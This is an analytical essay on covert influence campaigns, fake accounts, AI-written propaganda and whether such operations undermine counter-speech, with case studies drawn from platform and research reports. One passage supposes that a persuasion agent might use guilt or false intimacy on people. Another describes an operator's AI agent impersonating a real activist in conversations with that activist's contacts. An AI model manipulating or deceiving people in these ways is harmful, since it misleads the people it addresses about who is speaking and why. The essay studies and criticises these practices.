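# Coordinated influence operations and automated amplification as threats to open public debate

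## What covert influence campaigns are and why they are said to threaten debate

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it, who pays for it, or that the participants are working together. Governments, parties, companies and pressure groups run such operations, now largely on social media. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, gives a very simple example. Somebody sets up a hundred accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens of one country, and for a week all of them push the same political view. A citizen scrolling past sees what looks like a hundred people who agree, though one person may be running all the accounts and may not hold the view.

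The hundred accounts are an influence operation because they give a false picture of who is talking and how many people there are. What they post about their subject may be entirely true. They may, for example, call for a lower fuel tax and get every figure right. They don't need clever software either, since a few patient people with a list of passwords could post it all by hand.

### Four properties that people confuse

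The terms "bots", "fake accounts", "disinformation" and "coordinated campaigns" refer to four different properties, though people tend to use them interchangeably. Each property can occur without the other three.

Coordination means that several accounts act on a shared plan, whether or not they deceive anyone. A trade union that asks its members to write to their representatives in the same week, under their own names, is coordinating without deceiving anyone. Political campaigns do the online equivalent constantly. The communication researcher Shannon McGregor, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, calls it "a routine campaign practice".

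An inauthentic account misleads people about who runs it, even if it acts alone. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ill-intentioned user who operates one fake profile with no accomplices. That user may type every post personally and say only true things.

A bot is an account that software runs wholly or in part. Many bots deceive nobody. X's *Developer Agreement*, for example, lets automated accounts publish scheduled weather posts and earthquake alerts. When the platform was still called Twitter, it introduced a label that marks an account as automated and links to the human-run account responsible for it, according to Digital Trends' *Twitter rolls out automated label to identify good bots*.

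A person can spread false content without coordinating with others, hiding their identity or using automation. For example, a man might tell his neighbours, on his own profile, that the polls close at nine when they close at eight.

The distinction between coordination and automation appears in data as well as in definitions. Cinelli and colleagues cite studies that found little or no correlation between coordinated and automated accounts. Fan communities and groups of human trolls coordinate without automation.

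None of the four properties alone settles whether a campaign does harm. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 studies, treats authenticity and harmfulness as separate scales. Some hate groups organise under their members' real names, while participants in the Arab Spring protests hid theirs to escape surveillance and reprisals. An important difference from the hundred accounts is that each anonymous protester was one person who held the opinion.

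Real operations combine these properties to different degrees. In Kenya, Anthropic found one operator using Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator told the model to make them read like spontaneous remarks. This is astroturfing, which means presenting an organised or sponsored campaign as the unprompted support of ordinary people, and the deception was mainly about who was speaking. In Bangladesh, the content was false as well. Another lone operator, who noted privately that "no one knows the news is fake", produced invented news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024.

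### From front groups to AI-run accounts

The word astroturfing is older than the web. In 1985 the Texas senator Lloyd Bentsen received a large number of cards and letters prompted by insurance companies, and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial lawn. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller helped to create a National Smokers Alliance, which made support for smokers' rights look broader than it was. During the antitrust case against Microsoft, a group largely funded by the company phoned people under the pretext of a poll and sent those who were sympathetic sample letters to mail to officials. These campaigns hid their sponsors but still needed real people willing to sign. Specialists in such campaigns charged $25 to $75 for each constituent they persuaded to write.

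Social media let campaigns simulate public support without recruiting real constituents. By the 2010s some operators had offices full of paid staff posting under invented names, known as troll farms. The most famous is Russia's Internet Research Agency, which used Facebook to try to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Researchers have since tried to measure its effect on voters. However, Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), writing for Facebook in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, reported that most of the inauthentic activity the company saw was spam, usually motivated by money rather than politics.

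Language models have taken over much of the writing in influence campaigns and, more recently, some of the work of running them. The Bangladeshi operator had a program that called Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions, while a second program queued the finished videos for YouTube weeks ahead. A network that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, went further by using an AI agent, which is a language model set up to use software and pursue a goal over many steps with little prompting. The agent kept files of banned words and approved sources, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The operators also had it read some 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style, and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently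 didn't know an AI was writing to them. Researchers use the term AI swarm for many such agents working together, each with a lasting identity and all adjusting to how people react.

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, logged 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025. It classed 147 of them, or 27%, as involving AI, up from 41 the year before (EEAS, 2026). The service monitors only some regions and languages, so its figures are better evidence that AI use is growing than of how common it is across the internet.

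### Who runs them

State operators get the most attention. Anthropic describes an account that managed about 300 fake influencer profiles and that it tied, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It also found a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who wrote daily material for a local radio station and passed it off as the work of Central African journalists.

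Hired firms also run influence campaigns, though they have no view of their own to push. A French advertising agency built around 70 fake local news sites, with more than 250 fake commenters to support them, and rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A Turkish technology company sold a platform for Malaysian elections that managed roughly a thousand fake accounts. Its dashboard let users set how many artificial views each target should receive.

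Parties and their supporters, domestic interest groups and exile movements make up the rest. These kinds of operator easily overlap. The Kenyan operator, for example, used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands.

Hiring a firm also lets the client deny involvement, so attribution (establishing who ran or paid for a campaign) is the weakest part of many investigations. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League directed or funded the Bangladeshi operation that favoured it. Of the incidents the EEAS recorded in 2025, 65% have no attributed author, although the service says they show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

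### Three official definitions

Facebook, the company now called Meta, introduced the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018, when it announced further action against the Internet Research Agency. Its head of cybersecurity policy, Gleicher (2018), explained the phrase in *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* as people or organisations creating networks of accounts and pages to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. A 2019 version of the definition required fake accounts to be central to the operation. This excludes the letter-writing union, but it also excludes some odder cases. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve seats they did not intend to use at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted, since the teenagers had used no fake accounts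 and had not set out to mislead Facebook's users.

The current policy, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The policy applies regardless of content or ideology. The page's change log shows that Meta removed a requirement that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", though its security page still describes the behaviour that way. The log also shows that the policy used to forbid using fake accounts to deceive people about how popular something was. The current list mentions deception about identity and origin but not popularity, which is what the hundred accounts fake.

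The EU uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference". EEAS's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) proposed it as a replacement for "disinformation" and defined it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The means listed include fake accounts, forged letters, sham websites, harassment and the censorship of critics. The term therefore covers things that Meta's leaves out, including openly state-run broadcasters. Official and state-controlled outlets made up 9.5% of the most active channels that the EEAS mapped for 2025. The EU term excludes purely domestic campaigns, such as Kenyans astroturfing other Kenyans without foreign backing.

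Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate the information environment with the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence what people perceive, believe or do, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". Because this definition doesn't require concealment, the company can also count Russian state media staff who used Claude as a newsdesk for outlets widely known to be Russian.

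None of the three requires the content to be false, but they differ on nearly everything else. Mannocci and colleagues note that Google and Twitter each classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network, as an influence or information operation, while Reddit saw low-quality, one-sided posts that broke no rule. Counts of operations from different organisations therefore cannot be combined into a single total.

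### The argument in six premises

The claim that these campaigns endanger open debate bundles together several others. Spelled out, it has six premises.

1. **Faking who speaks, or how many, differs in kind from answering an opponent.** Counter-speech, which means answering speech one opposes with more speech instead of suppressing it, gives an audience another reason to weigh. A hundred masks give it false evidence about its neighbours. The EEAS paper of 2021 names the damage as a "distorted impression of public opinion".

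2. **False voices are cheap to make, and ranking systems read them as real interest.** Ranking systems are the software that decides which posts people see, and they take likes, shares and comments as signs that a post deserves an audience. Amplification, the raising of a message's visibility through repetition or engagement, can then turn forged attention into the real kind.

3. **Noise and attacks can deny a view a hearing without persuading anyone.** One method is flooding, publishing so much other material that a message becomes hard to find. Others go after the speaker. Meta lists "brigading", the use of mass comments or repeated messages to intimidate someone into silence, and "mass reporting", the abuse of complaint tools to get a person's account or posts taken down.

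4. **Apparent majorities change what people believe or say.** An apparent majority is the impression that most people hold a view, whether or not they do. It might alter private opinion, or it might only teach those who disagree to keep quiet.

5. **Real campaigns do this on a scale that matters.** Here it helps to keep reach, the number of real people who saw the material, apart from effect, the change in belief, speech or behaviour that it caused. The early signs do not favour the premise. Most of the content that Anthropic discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, though the company loses sight of material once it leaves Claude, and it shut some operations down before they could build an audience.

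6. **Defenders can find and counter campaigns without silencing genuine speakers.** Detection methods are fairly good at spotting coordination. According to Cinelli and colleagues, they have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic, or harmless from harmful, and some researchers have got round the difficulty by treating any exceptional degree of coordination as malicious.

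A person can consistently accept some of these premises and reject others. The first is a judgement about what people owe each other in an argument, and audience figures can't settle it, because running a network of fake citizens is an attempt to cheat even if nobody follows the accounts. The third and fourth describe different harms. A reporter who closes her account after a month of threats has left the debate even if the threats changed nobody's mind, while an invented majority might shift opinion in a forum where everybody is still free to talk. The argument could still hold if either of these two premises were false, but probably not if both were.

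Evidence for the fourth premise is not evidence for the fifth, because an experiment may show that people lean towards whatever looks popular even if no actual campaign reaches an audience. Being cheap to run does not give a campaign an audience. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified got hardly any visible response. Later campaigns may do better, particularly if the accounts become more convincing, but that is a forecast and needs its own support.

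The sixth premise is about the remedy. If it is false, the campaigns are just as harmful, but a platform or government that acts against them may take down the union's letter drive along with the hundred fake accounts. This risk is more worrying if the fifth premise is also in doubt, because genuine speakers would be harmed to protect the public from campaigns that hardly anyone saw.

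## Counter-speech and manipulation

The first premise is that one operator with a hundred fake accounts is doing something different in kind from a hundred citizens who answer a politician. To judge this premise, we need to know why counter-speech is worth protecting and how the operator affects the people who read the replies.

### The case for answering speech with speech

The classic defence of counter-speech is the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that people who silence a true opinion lose the chance to correct their own error, and that those who silence a false one lose the livelier grasp of the truth that comes from having to defend it. Because most opinions are partly right in practice, he wants opponents to debate each other. A person can't rely on their own teachers for the other side's arguments, but "must be able to hear them from persons who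 actually believe them", since only believers will do their utmost for the case. An invented citizen doesn't meet this standard because it has no beliefs, and the copywriter behind it may not believe the arguments either.

Mill knew that people argue unfairly, by hiding facts or misstating the other side's position. He thought the law should not intervene, largely because people do these things in good faith so often that they can rarely be blamed. People who run fake accounts don't have that excuse, because they pose as other citizens deliberately.

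In American law, the idea of counter-speech goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Anita Whitney, who had helped to found a Communist party in California. Brandeis voted with the majority, but in a separate opinion, which appears in Milestone Documents' *Whitney v. California*, he wrote that where there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". According to the National Constitution Center, the Court adopted this approach in Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), which generally bars the government from restricting speech unless the speech aims at immediate lawless action and is likely to cause it.

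Brandeis himself states one condition, that there must be time for a reply. He also counts on an active public. Blasi (2000), in *Brandeis and the First Amendment*, quotes his view that "the greatest menace to freedom is an inert people". Brandeis and Mill also seem to assume that listeners can hear the two sides, judge who is talking and tell roughly how many people agree.

Audiences need to hear both sides, because a rebuttal has no effect if nobody can find it. They also need to judge the source, because much public argument is testimony. When someone claims to have seen an accident or to work in a hospital, listeners who can't check the claim will consider who is speaking and what that person stands to gain.

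The number of people who agree with a claim is also evidence for it. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a proposed dam is safe, and thinks that each of her neighbours, judging separately, gets such questions right six times in ten. Each neighbour who calls the dam safe should raise her odds that it is safe by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, which raises her confidence from 50% to 98%. Real neighbours influence each other, so ten honest opinions are usually worth less than this, but they are still worth more than a single opinion. If one neighbour secretly wrote all ten messages, the reader's confidence should be only 60%, but she can reach 98% without any error in reasoning because her evidence was forged.

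Ordinary counter-speech is a poor remedy for forged messages that make a view seem more widely held than it is. An engineer who thinks a dam is dangerous can answer ten forged messages from supposed neighbours who call it safe, but however good her answer is, the reader will still believe that ten neighbours disagree with it. Only exposing the forgery corrects that belief. Exposure is also speech, so Brandeis's remedy of more speech still has some use here, but it takes investigators, who may need months.

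### A true argument from a fake person

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and fake accounts that post true claims help show where they differ. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes a real campaign aimed at Americans, in which ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government, promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential envoy. In a simpler, invented case, a public relations firm writes posts as Maria, a nurse who does not exist. Maria correctly says that closing her town's emergency ward would add twenty minutes to ambulance journeys. The firm's client is a hospital company that wants the ward to stay open.

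Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". On this account, being right about the ambulances is no defence, because what matters is whether people know what is influencing them. Maria's readers can see her argument but don't know the company is involved. It is less clear that the firm exploits a vulnerability, because trusting a nurse more than a company's press office is normally sensible. If relying on other people's honesty counts as a vulnerability, the definition fits Maria, but it also fits almost any successful lie.

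The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) raises a different difficulty. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure look like manipulation but are hard to miss. This matters little for Maria, who relies on disguise. It matters more for a crowd that openly hounds someone, because the target knows what the crowd is doing and may give in anyway.

Another family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. On a strict reading, Maria's post isn't manipulative, because a reader who checks the ambulance times and changes her mind has reasoned well, whoever wrote the post. But few guilt trips or uses of fake accounts would count as manipulation on that reading. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, has a version that fits better. He argues that manipulators exploit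 our ability to respond to reasons rather than disabling it. The woman with ten fake neighbours is a clear example, because the trick only works on somebody who treats other people's judgement as evidence.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulating someone as trying to lead her away from the ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it when it is relevant. A desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. The standard is the manipulator's own view of what is ideal for her, so someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood is neither manipulating nor lying.

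By this standard, the ambulance figure in Maria's post is honest counsel if the copywriter believes it and thinks it bears on the decision. The statement "I am a nurse" is manipulative because it is a lie. The figure could also be manipulative, even if true, if the copywriter thought it distracted from something more important. Noggle's example is Iago, who ruins Othello largely by drawing his attention to things that don't matter. Flooding someone with irrelevant facts until she can't concentrate on the relevant ones is also manipulative.

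According to Noggle, a racist who sincerely thinks his neighbours ought to be afraid, and says so, is not manipulating them, although he may be doing something worse. The French agency that rewrote the same story with opposite slants can't claim to be sincere, since nobody holds both views.

In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader theory, in which manipulation works by inducing mistakes. The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion, or giving in against one's better judgement. This theory covers pressure as well as trickery, so it could apply both to the reader who thinks Maria is a nurse and to the woman who deletes a post she still believes in because two hundred strangers are shouting at her.

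Except for the strict version of the bypassing-reason theory, all these theories can justify condemning a fake speaker who says something true. On these theories, she does wrong by misleading people about herself, even if her argument is good.

### Three questions

These definitions would be of little use to a moderator. Noggle admits that one can seldom tell whether a stranger is being manipulative, because that depends on what the stranger believes and intends. He therefore suggests that people examine their own conscience instead of blaming others. The philosopher Anne Barnhill's approach is more practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that for many purposes one can identify the specific feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. The conditions that counter-speech depends on can help identify which features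 to examine.

1. Identity: is anyone misrepresenting who is speaking or who is paying?
2. Headcount: is anyone misrepresenting how many independent people hold the view?
3. Hearing: does the act answer the opponent, or stop the opponent from being heard?

An act that misrepresents who is speaking or how many people are involved isn't simply counter-speech, even if it contains a good argument. Neither is an act that stops the opponent from being heard, even if everyone involved is honest about who they are. Supporters are independent if each has made up their own mind, so fifty people persuaded by the same leaflet still count as fifty supporters, while fifty people paid to post by the same employer may not.

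Misrepresenting who runs an account is different from withholding that information. Readers can see that an account called "Concerned Reader" doesn't name its operator, but the "Maria" account misleads them about who its operator is. A fair measure of the degree of misrepresentation is how much less weight a sensible reader would give the message if she knew the truth.

None of these three questions depends on whether the content is true. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) include truth in a similar scheme in *Beyond Disinformation*. They ask whether the content is careless with evidence, whether the actors are inauthentic, whether they coordinate, and whether the campaign discloses what it is doing. They rate a conspiracy theorist who posts pseudo-science under his own name as unlikely to be engaged in what they call strategic misrepresentation, and a bot campaign that posts careless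 content and poses as a grassroots movement as definitely engaged in it. They also give extra weight to coordination, which counts under the three questions only if it misleads people about how many hold a view or stops someone from being heard.

A network's motive also doesn't determine whether it is manipulative. Gleicher's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* described money-making networks in 2020, some of which used American political issues to draw people to pages full of advertisements or merchandise. He acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct. A platform may have good reasons to punish a spammer and a foreign ministry differently, but fake accounts selling T-shirts give a false impression of how many people are speaking, just as fake accounts praising a minister do.

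### Cases near the line

A woman in Tehran who criticises the government under a made-up name is speaking legitimately, as the Arab Spring protesters would be, because she claims nothing by using the name. Malkamäki and colleagues also regard hidden identity under a repressive regime as legitimate, as long as the anonymous speaker doesn't pretend to be somebody else. In practice the distinction is hard to draw, since she may need to give a false home town to keep the police from finding her. The false home town is harmless in a post about inflation, but it would matter if she wrote that she had seen the bodies in the local hospital when she actually lived five hundred miles away.

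The *Federalist Papers* are a less clear-cut case of legitimate persuasion than one might expect. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays under the name Publius, urging New Yorkers to ratify the US constitution. Publius was obviously a pen name, and sharing it made three writers look like one. In the first essay Hamilton told readers that "my motives must remain in the depository of my own breast", though everyone could judge his arguments.

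Hamilton and Madison had both sat in the convention that wrote the constitution. In the 37th essay of The Federalist, Madison has Publius conclude, as an outsider might, that the convention must have been unusually free of party animosity. Readers might have taken this compliment differently if they had known that Madison was partly praising himself. The pseudonym misled them in a small way about who was writing. If the three men behind Publius had posed as 85 separate citizens, they would have seriously misled readers about how many people were writing.

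A campaign that emails its supporters a script and asks them all to post it on Tuesday is not manipulation, because the supporters are real people who each chose to take part, even if copying a paragraph shows less commitment than writing one. Malkamäki and colleagues' scheme could lead to a harsher judgement, because it rates undisclosed coordination as likely misrepresentation even when the accounts are real. That rating is right for their example of a group that secretly organises to swing another community's online poll, but it does not seem right for a campaign whose organisers simply don't announce themselves. The campaign would start to become manipulative if volunteers posted from five accounts each.

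A rule against fake accounts misses influencers who hide that someone is paying them, because they are real people using their own names. They still mislead the audience about who is behind the message. If ten of them are paid by the same sponsor but appear to have reached the same opinion separately, they may also mislead the audience about how many people independently hold it. Some may have agreed with the sponsor all along, which makes the apparent level of support more accurate but doesn't excuse hiding the payment. A clear notice that the sponsor is paying them would fix the problem.

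A labelled AI agent that corrects factual errors also passes the test, provided that readers can find out who runs it. Malkamäki and colleagues see no strategic misrepresentation in openly automated accounts that share news or public announcements. Readers don't mistake such an account for another citizen who agrees. But a labelled agent can still manipulate people. If told to win them over, it might end up using guilt or false intimacy because they work, even though nobody chose those methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without regard to whether the method shows them reasons. On that view, an operator who didn't bother to check the agent's methods is at fault. An agent that answers every post by one critic within seconds, all day long, may also fail the test of whether others can get a hearing,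 even if all its corrections are accurate.

### Covert accounts for a cause one favours

It is easy to apply the questions to an enemy. The same Meta report that describes several Russian operations also describes a network that urged Europeans to support Ukraine's military and beware of Russian influence. Meta says it removed 72 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, and found links to a Ukrainian expatriate. The network built websites that posed as local news outlets in the countries it targeted, including Germany, Italy and Latvia. It filled them with articles written by a language model, mixed in political material, and used fake journalist accounts to back up the invented bylines. One set of accounts spread the links while another posted identical text in quick succession.

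Many readers will agree with that message. The network still deceives people about who is speaking and how many they are, as does a Russian network in the report that ran a sham outlet called "Pulse Media UA" and wrote about war fatigue. Anyone who excuses the pro-Ukraine network but condemns the Russian one has to explain why it is acceptable to mislead Latvians about who writes their local news when the writer is on the right side. The pro-Ukraine Instagram accounts had only about 500 followers, which limits the damage, but the journalists were still fake.

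A harder case is PRISONBREAK, a network of more than fifty X accounts that posed as Iranians and called for the overthrow of the Islamic Republic. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues investigated it for the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, in *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025). The operators created the accounts in 2023 but made 99.5% of their posts after January 2025. On 23 June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, notorious for its treatment of political prisoners, from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate, and several international news outlets republished it as real. Other accounts claimed to have heard the blasts. From 12:36 the network told residents to go to the prison and free the inmates, saying the area was safe. One such post reached 46,000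 views, but the rest got almost none and the call failed.

The network also faked a BBC Persian article and two BBC Persian videos. It took other people's clips of people chanting against the supreme leader in their neighbourhoods and claimed to have filmed them locally. It shared a video in which AI likenesses of three well-known Iranian singers perform an altered protest song that calls for revolution. Fittarelli and colleagues think that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most likely ran the operation, mainly because the posts were timed so closely to the air strikes. They could not prove it, and they think it possible, though less likely, that a US agency ran it.

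PRISONBREAK misleads people about who is speaking, and its false witnesses and borrowed chanting also mislead them about how many people are. In its defence, Iran censors its press and jails its critics, so the country lacks the conditions that open counter-speech needs to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who can't act openly, such as prisoners, often resort to manipulation. Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, the deception counts against the act, but the lives saved outweigh it.

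Unlike the interrogator, who deceives the person who planted the bomb, PRISONBREAK deceived the people it claimed to be helping. It invited them to walk to a place where, according to the Iranian authorities, the strikes killed 80 people. The fake song attributed a call for an uprising to each of the three singers, who live in Iran and have all been imprisoned for supporting earlier protests. One of them, Toomaj Salehi, had been sentenced to death, though the sentence was later overturned. A dissident who lies about her name to stay out of jail takes most of the risk herself, whereas these operators passed it to others. If a state with an air force was behind the network, weakness doesn't excuse the deception either.

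In 2024 Reuters reported that the American military, too, had run a covert campaign, aimed at turning Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine during the pandemic. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, many of which posed as Filipinos, that matched descriptions given by former officials. If an American general had criticised the vaccine under his own name, Filipinos would have allowed for the rivalry between the United States and China. The fake accounts prevented this by hiding the source.

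### Money and anonymity

A billionaire can lawfully buy a month of television advertising, endow a research institute and pay canvassers to knock on every door in a state. Someone with a hundred fake accounts gets far less attention for far less money, so it seems odd to condemn him and not the billionaire. One might even see fake accounts as a form of advertising that poor groups can afford.

An advertisement that names its sponsor lets people see that one rich person is paying for the message and take that into account. Similarly, in Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent campaign spending but upheld rules that make spenders disclose it. This reasoning covers only open spending. An institute that passes off its donors' message as independent research misleads people about who is speaking, even if it breaks no law, as did the tobacco industry's National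 Smokers Alliance. Even with full disclosure, a billionaire can reach far more people than most others can, which is a separate unfairness that banning fake accounts won't fix.

Allowing replies won't stop manipulation, because people with money can buy replies too. Meta removed 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an operation in Israel that it believed worked for several clients. Automated accounts in the network used AI to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts to make the posts look popular.

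The objection that identification rules threaten anonymous speech is harder to answer. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state elections commission fined her $100. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995) the Supreme Court ruled for her, citing the *Federalist Papers* among other examples of anonymous writing. "Anonymity is a shield from the tyranny of the majority," wrote Justice John Paul Stevens. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier because nobody has to answer for it. People with unpopular opinions have the most to lose from being identified, so a rule that exposes speakers will silence them first.

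In principle, the three questions are consistent with this, since they allow people to withhold their names. But strictly speaking, McIntyre's plural signature overstated how many people were involved, because she wrote the leaflets herself and only her son and a friend helped distribute them. Hardly anyone would want to punish that, which is a reason to treat the questions as matters of degree.

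Enforcement is difficult because someone has to check whether a hundred pseudonyms belong to a hundred people, and identity checks on every user would create a list of dissidents that governments could demand. Investigators can sometimes detect fake accounts without learning who runs them. Fittarelli and colleagues noticed that the PRISONBREAK accounts posted during office hours and made at least three-quarters of their posts from X's desktop site, and that about half had registered with the same unusual email domain. These patterns were enough to show that the accounts' Iranian personas were fake, but not who had created them. The researchers say that confirming this would have required account data that X does not share with them.

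## How a campaign produces and amplifies false voices

A campaign that wants to post as a hundred fake citizens has to decide what they are for, get them past a platform's sign-up checks, and give them names, faces and opinions. Other accounts or websites then have to carry their posts to people who don't follow them. According to the second premise, all of this is now cheap, and the software that ranks posts counts the resulting activity as real interest. Investigators have documented well how campaigns create fake accounts, but it is harder to establish how much false attention turns into real attention, because platforms publish little about how they rank posts.

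### Clients and aims

Some campaigns are run for paying customers. Anthropic concluded that LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. It produced at least 8,913 articles, including 318 about the Democratic Republic of Congo that typically took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. Customers with a stake in that conflict may have paid for these articles, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

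The Malaysian platform was more like a software product. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company that sold access to it, used census data and millions of voter records to target arguments about race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The company advertised it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". One request was for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account, to support him. The dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one senior official, but those numbers come from the seller's own software, and the seller has a reason to exaggerate them.

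Governments may also work through intermediaries. Meta removed a network run from France and Spain that promoted Russian interests to audiences in France and seven African countries. It linked the network to freelancers who were probably working for Russian clients. The operators spent about $21,400 on advertising, first attracting followers with non-political patriotic material and then showing them political posts. About 184,200 accounts followed the network's pages.

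### Accounts and what they cost

Most platforms ask a new user for a phone number and text a code to it. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards get around this check by receiving the codes for their customers, and they charge for each code. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index tracks their prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study in *Science* that introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

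The price of verifying a fake account varies widely by country. In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). The researchers attribute the high prices to SIM card costs and photo ID requirements. By platform, the global average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

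At eight cents each, 200 verifications cost $16, but failed attempts raise the total. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big supplier and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms can now block. A buyer who succeeds 21% of the time and pays for failures needs about 950 attempts to get 200 accounts. Those attempts cost $76, which is still less than one American copywriter earns in a day.

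Prices in the index also hint at political demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, Telegram verification prices rose by an average of 12% and WhatsApp verification prices by 15%. Users of both apps can see which country a phone number comes from, so a campaign needs local numbers. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily comment on an election in another. They think influence operations probably caused the rise, although scammers exploiting elections could also push prices up.

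Some suppliers appear to stockpile accounts before selling them. Meta acted against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and it believes the producers were storing them until they were old enough to be more useful. The company describes the case under fraud and doesn't connect it to politics, but a buyer could use the same accounts for either purpose.

### Invented people and their material

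Even a verified account needs a persona. Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic persona" for an invented person whose photograph, videos, biography and even research articles are all AI-generated. "Ani, 25" was probably one such persona. She supposedly split her time between Berlin and Yerevan, and she promised honest opinions about Armenia. Moscow's ANO Dialog ran the network behind her before Armenia's June 2026 parliamentary election. An Iranian network targeting Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries invented researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates.

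LKM's operators published articles under the names of invented journalists. Besides rewriting real news reports, they had Claude write original ones, all to fixed lengths and layouts. Each article contained three or four links to other pages on the site to raise the site's search ranking. The operators sometimes added political content to stories that had none. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region.

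The Malaysian platform had its own outlet, "Malaysia Pulse". Its software took reports by real Malaysian journalists, had the model rewrite them several times and published them under invented names. The outlet also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state media after removing any mention of where they came from.

ANO Dialog and a Russian public relations firm also manufactured opinion polls, using a fictitious research institute as cover in Moldova. The questions were often leading and emotionally charged, and the operators advertised the answers as trustworthy statistics. A single chart of such results can make a view appear to have majority support without the need to invent thousands of fake citizens. In the United States, the same campaign asked people whether they liked the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev while promoting favourable articles about him, so it may also have used polls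 to check its progress.

### Boosting and spreading the message

New accounts have few followers, so operators often use other fake accounts to make them look active. The Israeli network that commented automatically on its own posts called this method "Mother-Child". Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in France, Britain, Australia and elsewhere. Anyone who came across one of them would find a discussion already under way. The network spent only about $100 on advertising, but about 248,000 accounts, some of which may also have been fake, followed its Instagram profiles.

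The campaign then places the material on sites it doesn't appear to control. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles that appeared on Sputnik's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, both Russian state media. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them. Readers who checked a claim could find several publications that seemed to confirm it independently. ANO Dialog's American campaign placed an article praising Dmitriev on a site that publishes material for a fee, then advertised the article.

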